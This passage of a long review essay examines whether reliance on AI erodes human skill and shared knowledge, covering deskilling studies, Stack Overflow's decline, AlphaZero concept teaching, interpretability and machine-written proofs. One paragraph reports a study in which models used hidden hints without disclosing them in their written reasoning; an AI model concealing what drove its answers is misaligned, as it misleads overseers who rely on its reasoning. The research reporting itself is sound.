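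The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers the outages of a single week, while the note covered several months. An engineer who types in a change on an AI tool's advice has also made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code. Both the denial and the note could therefore be literally accurate. Bad advice from an AI tool hardly seems "unrelated to AI," though the engineer might have made the same mistake by reading the old wiki page himself.

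None of this shows whether Amazon's engineers understood their systems, and Ginac, who uses the case as an illustration, says the same. An engineer who knew the system well might have noticed that the advice was out of date, but nobody outside Amazon knows what this one knew or how rushed he was. By Roytburg's figures, Amazon had also laid off about 30,000 corporate workers since October, and Naur would have expected such layoffs to reduce a company's understanding of its systems even without AI. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the US Digital Service, nevertheless wrote in Military Times that AI coding tools had apparently caused the outages. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that Amazon's staff thought AI-assisted changes were part of the problem.

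### Libraries, compilers and explanations on request

Many programmers would reply that they have always used code they hadn't read, by building on libraries of ready-made code and copying solutions from websites. Tavantzis and colleagues accept this, but say that AI changes the scale and speed. A widely used library also has thousands of other users who have already run into its faults, an advantage that code newly written by an LLM for one company lacks.

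One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed compared AI to compilers. Programmers at first distrusted compilers and checked the machine code they produced, but most eventually stopped, and he expects the same to happen with AI. Hardly any programmer today could follow the machine code of their own program, and this rarely harms them.

The comparison works only up to a point. A compiler follows fixed rules, so a programmer who understands the source code can rely on the machine code to do the same thing. A request in English leaves a lot open, and the LLM fills the gaps with guesses. For example, someone who asks for a program that retries failed payments may not say whether a retry should keep its old key. Programmers can also rely on a compiler to behave the same way tomorrow, whereas another interviewee said that running the same model on the same tasks twice could give different scores.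 The comparison would hold only if people wrote specifications so exact that the LLM's guesses no longer mattered.

AI can also explain code, including code whose authors left long ago. A team that inherited 200,000 lines from the 1990s could end up understanding more of its system with AI than without it, which may be the best argument against the worry that maintainers will stop understanding their systems. Some of the programmers in the review use LLMs this way, and a maintainer can check an explanation of what the code does by running the code.

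Explanations of why code was written a certain way are harder to check. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that some reasons exist only in people's heads, and that he can ask the developer but the model can't. A programmer in the review warns that an AI may instead make up a reason and present it confidently. But using AI could also produce better records than people left before. Some teams now save their instructions to the agent with the code, which preserves at least part of the intent, and many human programmers never wrote down that much.

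### A test that nobody has run

Ginac has proposed a way to test whether the debt is real. Suppose AI writes 10% of the code at one company and 80% at another, and both run similar payment systems. Before anything fails, examiners take away the AI tools and ask the maintainers to explain part of the system, predict the effect of a change and find a planted fault. They then wait for real failures and time how long each company takes to notice the problem and how long it then takes to find the cause.

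Ginac predicts that both companies will notice failures equally fast, because noticing them depends mostly on alarms. But he expects the second company to take longer to find the cause when the failure is in a part that none of its maintainers could have explained. He is wrong if its maintainers do just as well in the examination or find the causes just as quickly.

Comparing two companies would not be enough to isolate the effect of AI, because complicated systems, high staff turnover and poor monitoring also slow diagnosis. Microsoft took 15 hours to start reversing the human-written change that caused its email failure in November. Researchers would need to compare many companies with similar system complexity, staff turnover and monitoring, and nobody has run such a study.

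Repeating the examination with the AI tools switched on would also help, because it would distinguish maintainers who can find the fault only with AI from those who can't find it at all. If maintainers can find it only with AI, their company would mainly need to know how often the AI is wrong about its own code, and what to do when it isn't available.

Whether maintainers *still* understand their systems is harder to establish, because nobody seems to have tested them this way before AI arrived. A company could get a rough idea by testing the same people on older parts of the system that they wrote by hand and newer parts that AI wrote. Tavantzis and colleagues advise keeping scores for whole teams and never using them to judge individuals, since engineers who fear for their jobs won't readily admit that they can't explain part of the system.

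## Does dependence reduce skill and common knowledge?

One fear about depending on AI is that individuals will lose skills they stop using, or never acquire them, and that the public stock of explanations will shrink. Few software teams measured how well they understood their systems before AI arrived, but some hospitals were already recording how often their doctors found what they were looking for, and those records help assess this fear.

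Dependence could reduce skill without reducing common knowledge, or the reverse. Hardly anyone can still work out a square root by hand, but anyone who wants the method can look it up. And a country's doctors might all keep their skills while its medical journals ran out of case reports, because doctors with a puzzling case asked a chatbot and never wrote the case up.

### Doctors looking for polyps

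In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for small growths called polyps. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI program that marks possible polyps on the screen, as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If AI caused the fall, it did so within three months, among 19 doctors with an average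 of nearly 28 years' experience.

The fall is too large to attribute to chance, but this part of the study only compares two periods. The trial chose AI days at random, which makes them comparable with other days, but it did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI program arrived. Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the free places to people on their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but patients in the two periods may have differed in other ways. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

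On AI days in the second period, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had any AI, which makes other explanations hard to rule out. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials made such programs look better than they were by comparing them with doctors whose unaided work had got worse. But perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with or without AI. About two thirds of the shortfall came from five of the 19 doctors, and the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

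*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study. A contrary result appeared in June 2026. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

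| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last columns in either group. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the program, then returned to about their earlier level without it.

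This study isn't randomised either, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss.

Both results could still be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, more like a lapse of attention than forgetting. If so, hospitals should worry most about times when the program breaks down.

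### Learning less in the first place

Beginners who use AI may never acquire a skill in the first place, unlike the Polish doctors, who already had one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

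The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks available, though Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need for checking what an AI writes. Programmers without the chatbot had met more errors during the tasks (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them themselves. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, although four people in the other group ran out of time.

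Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
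| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The table is a weak basis for advice because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the programmers had no reason to care about Trio once they had been paid. So the experiment is good evidence that using a chatbot can reduce what people learn in an hour, but weaker evidence about what they will know after a year.

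*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutor version that gave hints, or without AI.

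*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises the results: students with the plain chatbot did 48% better than the group without AI in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody could use AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the exam gap at 0.19 standard deviations, which would move a student in the middle of a group of 100 down about eight places. With the tutor version, the gap was only 0.01. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against calling this a gain, since the students learned no more than those without AI.

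The two chatbots differed in their willingness to give answers, but teachers had also supplied the tutor version with correct solutions, while the plain one often got the maths wrong. Some of the harm may therefore have come from mistakes that newer models wouldn't make. The students didn't notice much of the harm. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about what they had learned.

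Later results are mixed. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues (2026) in which AI improved people's maths and reading, but they then gave up sooner and did worse without it. The paper's own study covers millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over eleven quarters since ChatGPT appeared. It links AI to less time on problems and less learning, but it wasn't a randomised experiment and, according to FutureEd's *From the Field*, has not been peer reviewed.

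However, *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring* cites a randomised physics study by Kestin and colleagues in which students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a good class. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports favourable results from a randomised trial in British schools, where human tutors checked the AI's messages before students saw them. Both studies measured learning soon after the tutoring. An AI that makes students think seems to help them, or at least not to hurt them, but many students with homework due the next day will prefer one that doesn't make them think.

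### Fewer public questions

None of these experiments measured the body of explanations that people share. The best evidence on that comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. New questions fell from about 200,000 a month at their 2014 peak to fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, according to the site's own data.

The decline began years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so chatbots can't have caused all of it. Many common questions already had answers, moderators closed new ones as duplicates, and newcomers often found the site unfriendly. Some programmers moved to private chat groups.

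In a 2024 paper, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the others. Because the paper compares trends, anything else that affected the sites differently could distort the result, and Russian programmers faced many other disruptions in those months.

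The same researchers found no significant change in how users rated the posts, and experienced users reduced their posting about as much as new ones. That suggests the lost posts included some useful exchanges as well as repetitive questions. In another 2024 study, Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen found no similar decline in programmers' communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there partly to socialize.

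Wikipedia has held up better. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported that human visits had fallen about 8% in a year, and blamed AI answers and social media. Editors don't necessarily leave when readers do, but Liang Lyu, James Siderius and colleagues found in 2025 that both editing and reading fell more for new, popular articles that resembled what ChatGPT could write than for other articles. If people stopped visiting, Wikipedia would keep its existing articles, but they would slowly go out of date.

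### Why it can pay everyone to stop contributing

People might not keep a public archive going, even if it is very useful. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 paper by Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents a model of why. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of one's own case. People who work hard on their own case also add a little to general knowledge, and this addition mostly benefits others.

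A much simpler version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Let *S* be the share of the general knowledge that is still available and up to date, and let *q* be how well someone judges the particular case. The decision is worth 100 × *S* × *q* points. A person who works it out herself gets *q* up to 0.9 but spends effort worth 20 points. The machine reaches only 0.8, but costs her nothing. While the stock is complete, her choices are:

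Work it out: 100 × 1 × 0.9 − 20 = 70

Take the machine's answer: 100 × 1 × 0.8 = 80

She takes the machine's answer, and so does everyone else. Suppose a tenth of the stock of general knowledge goes out of date each year, and people used to replace it as a by-product of their work but no longer do. Because the machine's answer still relies on that stock, its value falls from 80 in the first year to 72 in the second, about 65 in the third and 28 by the eleventh.

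From the third year on, everyone is worse off than when they all did the work and got 70 points each. But no one gains by being the only person to go back to it. In the third year, a person who worked out her own answer would get about 53 points (100 × 0.81 × 0.9 − 20), which is less than she gets by using the machine. Her effort would restore a tiny part of the stock of shared knowledge, and other people would get nearly all the benefit.

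The machine would have done less damage if it had judged cases at only 0.6, because its answer would have been worth 60 at the start and people would have kept doing the work themselves to get 70. Acemoglu and his colleagues get a similar result, in which more accurate advice helps society up to a point and then leaves it worse off.

The predicted collapse depends mostly on the assumption that only human effort renews the stock of shared knowledge. If machines added findings that people could check and reuse, the stock could grow even while everyone relied on the machines. The collapse also requires people to give up effort readily when a substitute is available. Some won't, because they are paid to do research or enjoy showing others that they are right. Evidence from Stack Overflow suggests that many contributors do stop, but nobody has measured whether enough people across a whole society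 would stop to cause a collapse.

### Many people with one adviser

Common knowledge could also become less varied without shrinking. If three doctors each miss one diagnosis in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same diagnosis in 1 case in 1,000. If they all rely on the same program, all three could miss it in 1 case in 10, and second and third opinions would add very little.

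Using different AI models may not prevent shared mistakes as well as it seems to. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

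People's framings can also converge. In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from an AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as better, but those stories were also more alike. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of American news articles are now at least partly written by AI. The researchers, who work at Google, also worry that people will stop reviewing what AI systems produce.

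Sameness can make errors easier to correct, though. A million people with the same textbook share its errors, but the publisher can correct them in the next edition. A company can correct a popular model in much the same way, provided someone who doesn't depend on it notices the error.

### The missing impurity

The case of Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads, did not involve AI, but it shows how hard it can be to recover lost knowledge. A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank from 1975 to 1989. The government needed more when it later began to refurbish the warheads.

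In March 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how it made a material called Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Problems with Fogbank added $69 million to the refurbishment programme and delayed it by at least a year.

The report focuses on the missing experts, but an account that Los Alamos National Laboratory published later that year adds another cause. The old material had contained an impurity that it needed to work properly. The new batches lacked it because the modern process removed the ingredient that produced it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so nobody had written it down, and asking them wouldn't have helped.

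So Fogbank is partly a case of lost knowledge and partly a case of what Zittrain calls intellectual debt. The old plant could make the material without anyone fully understanding why the method worked, as long as nobody changed it. The engineers who restarted production had to find an explanation that nobody had worked out before. They found it, but they had samples of the old material to compare with the new, a generous budget and a government that badly wanted the answer. A firm that wants to rebuild a discarded way of judging loans may have none of these.

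### What happens to the time saved

People have worried about losing skills since writing began. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, accept that earlier tools mostly led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work. Calculators are a good example. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where children were still learning them.

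Like Heidari and Mohseni, Gutoreva and colleagues think AI is different because it also takes over judging the results. Gutoreva and colleagues blame careless delegation more than the technology, but they present an argument and no measurements.

If people move from doing the work to checking it, their new job may depend on the old skill. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI fell furthest behind the others at finding errors. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills, but many struggled to keep track of where the plane was and to work out which instrument had failed, abilities a pilot needs when monitoring an autopilot.

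However, a test of old skills alone misses any new skills people gain from a tool, which can make the tool look worse than it is. A programmer who has forgotten some of Trio may have learned to design larger systems, and neither the quiz nor the colonoscopy figures could have measured that gain.

Settling the first claim would take years of data on the same people. Hospitals could randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, test both groups without it every six months, and test whatever new skills the AI group was supposed to gain. The trials would need to run long enough to show whether any lost skill returns after a few weeks of unaided practice. Schools could do the same and record what students did with the hours they saved.

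To test the second claim, researchers could sample new questions in medicine, law and programming each year and measure what share have a public answer that a person can find and check without asking an AI. Counting posts isn't enough, because if that share held steady while posting on Stack Overflow fell sharply, the explanations would just have moved somewhere else.

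## Can people learn what opaque systems know?

A bank whose experienced loan officers have all retired still has its risk model. If somebody could work out what the model had learned about borrowers and teach it to new staff, the bank could again explain its lending decisions, perhaps better than the old officers could, though this would take effort. A few researchers have tried this kind of teaching, mostly with games, because it is easy to tell whether players have improved.

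### Three grades of machine learning

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes three grades of learning program that Donald Michie defined in 1988. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in an explicit form, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its rules to people, who then do measurably better than they could by studying the data alone.

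The loan network is a weak learner. A program that produced a one-page decision tree would be a strong learner. The program would be ultra-strong if loan officers who studied the tree judged new applications better than equally able officers who had spent the same time studying the old loan files.

With Michie's top grade, researchers can measure how good an explanation is, but for a long time hardly any did. Statlog, a European project, ran about 400 comparisons of learning programs on industrial data, but nobody on the project measured whether people could understand what the programs had learned. Muggleton and Michie complained about this in 1996.

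Stephen Muggleton and colleagues first demonstrated ultra-strong learning in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, in which a program learns from examples and writes its conclusions as logical rules that translate fairly easily into English. They taught people a relational concept, one that depends on how things are connected, as "grandparent" does. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, people could not reliably work out the concept from the examples but could apply the program's definition to new cases.

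This passes Michie's test, but the researchers had chosen the concept themselves, so the program taught its pupils something that other people already knew.

### Correct rules that made players worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, used a game with nine territories on three islands, each territory marked with one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square in noughts and crosses, and each winning set to a line. They disguised the game because explanations had shown no consistent effect in three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses. Many of the adults in those trials already played well, and the schoolchildren were overwhelmed.

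A program called MIPlain learned to win at tic-tac-toe and wrote out its rules. The rules depend on "pairs". A player has a pair when two of their marks lie in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent then can't win on the next turn and can block only one of the pairs. To win in three moves, a player should create exactly one pair, chosen so that the two-move rule applies after the opponent blocks it.

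Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online to play a game. The players first answered 15 questions about the best move. They then trained on nine positions, with the right answers shown, and answered 15 more questions. During training, half of them also saw MIPlain's explanations in words and pictures. The researchers compared 58 players whose first scores were middling, 29 in each group.

On two-move wins, the group that saw the reasons did better afterwards than the other group, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Seeing the reasons did not help on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the group that saw the reasons got worse, a result that would arise by chance only about 5 times in 1,000. A separate sample of 13 students was too small to show much. MIPlain's rules were correct in every case, so a correct explanation can leave people worse off than no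 explanation.

Ai and colleagues think an explanation must be short enough to learn and must save effort compared with working out the answer. They call the range between these two limits a "cognitive window". The one-move rule amounts to "make a move that wins", so it saves no effort. The three-move rule takes seven logical clauses to write out. From players' own descriptions, Ai and colleagues estimated that the online group could take in about two clauses and the students about four, so players probably remembered only part of the rule. Someone who recalls "make exactly one pair" and forgets the rest will pass up better moves.

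The players' descriptions also raise a doubt about Michie's test. Fifteen players who had seen the reasons wrote 37 descriptions of how they had chosen a move in two-move positions, and only two were good. The researchers asked mainly about moves that players got wrong or hesitated over, so this figure probably understates how well they could explain their choices. Still, an explanation may help people play better without their being able to pass it on. Michie's test would count them as taught, even though the shared stock of explanations would be no larger.

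Inductive logic programming also needs an expert to prepare each new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether a language model could write the explanations instead. Short explanations by human experts helped the learners who started out stronger. The model's explanations didn't help, although people rated them as better.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that a machine can teach people something new comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its network still came to represent many of the ideas that human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that human players don't use (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap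 through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

One layer of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers for each chess position. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. They multiply each number by its weight and add up the results to score how strongly the concept is present in that position.

They found the weights by using AlphaZero's own search. Before it moves, the program explores many possible continuations, and the researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected. They had a computer look for weights *v* that would score the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step, while keeping the weights as small as possible in total:

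minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … , subject to *v* · *z*(preferred) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected)

Here *z* stands for the network's numbers at a given step. Suppose there were only three, (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 1) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, so whatever the second number represents may be part of the reason for AlphaZero's choice. One comparison is weak evidence, so the method uses many steps and several rejected lines at once. Keeping the weights small sets most of them to zero, which keeps irrelevant material in each concept to a minimum.

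Most of the concepts this produced were useless or familiar. The researchers had tried to avoid elementary ones by using only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves. They then filtered the results twice.

The researchers first filtered the concepts for teachability. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

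The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in games between grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of every 1,000 concepts, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. A concept that grandmasters know but rarely play could also pass, so the filter may slightly overcount novel concepts.

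Four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders, then each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
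| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%, where "solved" means that they chose AlphaZero's move.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moves it two squares further, where it tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move leaves a weakness near Black's king, so after this apparent waste of time White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

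### How much four people can show

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which is about right. The result makes it likely that some people can learn some of what AlphaZero learned, but it can't show how much they can learn or whether weaker players would benefit.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But scores change by whole puzzles, and any set of whole-number changes that fits these results has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

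Another possible explanation, besides luck, is that studying AlphaZero's answers simply taught the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less of a problem with such experienced players, who look for unusual ideas all the time. They may be right, but they could have checked by giving some of the grandmasters random positions, just as they had trained the early version of AlphaZero on random positions as a comparison.

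The study also did not give the concepts proper names. The researchers describe the one in the bishop puzzle as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, and they admit that their descriptions may miss some of its depth. In a way, the grandmasters got entries from something like Thompson's endgame table, but much better chosen. They could learn the concepts from examples, as good players do, but would also have to use examples to teach them.

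### How a language model adds

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain in words what a network does. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) compares this work to biology, because both involve finding a system's working parts and interfering with them to see what happens. One of its examples is CLIP, a program that matched pictures with text. If someone stuck a paper label saying "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say ordinary testing could not have predicted this. Researchers later found units inside CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

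Researchers can now often find patterns of activity in language models that correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular city. They can trace how some of these patterns lead to an answer, then suppress one and see whether the answer changes. One of the clearest findings is from 2025, when Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

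Researchers found that a language model adds two numbers through two pathways working side by side. One estimates the rough size of the answer. The other uses only the last digits to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Suppose the rough pathway narrows the sum to somewhere between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the answer is 95. Nobody programmed this method, and few people would have guessed it, but anyone can follow it once they have seen it.

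In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of what the model computed, and that people needed a few hours to make sense of the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. Later that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards more limited, practical questions.

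Nobody knows whether better methods will work on the remaining prompts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say that the whole field depends on a conjecture that people can understand any method a network learns that works on new cases. They call this the principle of explanatory optimism. The addition example supports it a little, but addition is also a task where one would expect a short method to exist. The three-move rule in the island game was understandable too, at least to the researchers, but the players still failed to learn it.

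### Fluent explanations and faithful ones

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This is a clear and correct explanation of why the sum is 95, but it does not describe what happened inside the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. It can predict the same outputs, or its steps can match the model's own steps. The school method predicts the outputs well, but its steps don't match the model's. This doesn't matter to a child learning arithmetic, but it matters to someone maintaining the model, because the two methods produce different errors. A person who forgets to carry gets 85, whereas a model whose rough estimate is too low might get 85 on some sums and not on others, and the school method wouldn't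 explain why.

Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the right answer into questions. When the models had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Newer models may well do better, but a reader can't tell from the reasoning alone whether something is missing.

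Most people come across AI explanations when a program shows one next to its answer. The explanation is meant to help them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites four studies to conclude that explanations don't reliably do this. In one, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

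Suppose a program is right 80 times in 100, and explanations lead people to accept 80% of its answers instead of 70%, regardless of whether the answers are right. Out of 100 answers, people now accept 64 right ones instead of 56, and 16 wrong ones instead of 14. Their decisions may well improve overall, because the program is usually right. But they are no better at noticing when it is wrong, and their decisions will get worse if the program becomes less accurate.

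Explanations can help people notice an AI's mistakes when they make its advice easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with advice from an AI. Explanations that made the advice easy to check reduced overreliance on the AI when the mazes were hard and checking unaided took a lot of effort, but made little difference when the mazes were easy. This fits the island game, where the only rule that helped was one that saved effort. It also suggests why "your debts raised your score" does so little for a loan applicant, who can't use it to check whether the score is right.

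People's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance on AI with designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their decision before showing them the AI's. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The learners who preferred explanations written by a language model made a similar mistake. A company that chose its explanations by customer preference would probably end up with fluent ones.

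### Proofs that teach nobody

In mathematics, someone can be certain that a result is true and still not know why. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue without giving one colour to all three numbers in any set like 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. They showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not once 7,825 is included. Their computer divided the problem into cases and ruled out every one, producing a proof of about 200 terabytes. A separate program can check the proof, but readers can't learn from it what is special about 7,825, because it amounts to showing that every attempt fails.

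On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. The company announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and The Next Web described them in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument against fixed rules of logic. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

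A Lean check removes nearly all doubt about a proof's steps, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because a slip in a definition can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. A checked proof can also be as unhelpful to a reader as the 200-terabyte proof. If a specialist needed two weeks to study each manuscript properly, all 722 would take one person nearly 28 years, so it will be some time before anyone knows how much people can learn from them.

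Mathematicians have disagreed about how much this matters since the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. William Thurston, a leading geometer, wrote in 1994 that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand the theorem, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true. He had seen a similar problem with his own early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved so many results so quickly, in papers so hard to learn from, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. He later spent much more of his time helping others to think as he did. Several hundred unexplained theorems from a machine might also drive some mathematicians out of a field.

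Formal checking can also produce understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked for help checking a difficult proof of his that he didn't entirely trust. A group of volunteers spent about 18 months translating it into Lean. They had to take the proof apart by hand and find simpler versions of some steps. Scholze said this showed him what made his argument work, which he hadn't seen when he wrote it. If a machine had written the Lean proof overnight, he would have known that his proof was correct but might not have learned why it worked.

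The most complete example so far of people learning from an opaque system may be a theorem about knots. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind, working with the mathematicians Marc Lackenby and András Juhász, trained a network to predict a property of knots called the signature from measurements of their geometry. The network did far better than chance, so the signature had to be connected to the geometry, but the predictions didn't show how. The team then tested which measurements the predictions depended on and found that three mattered most.

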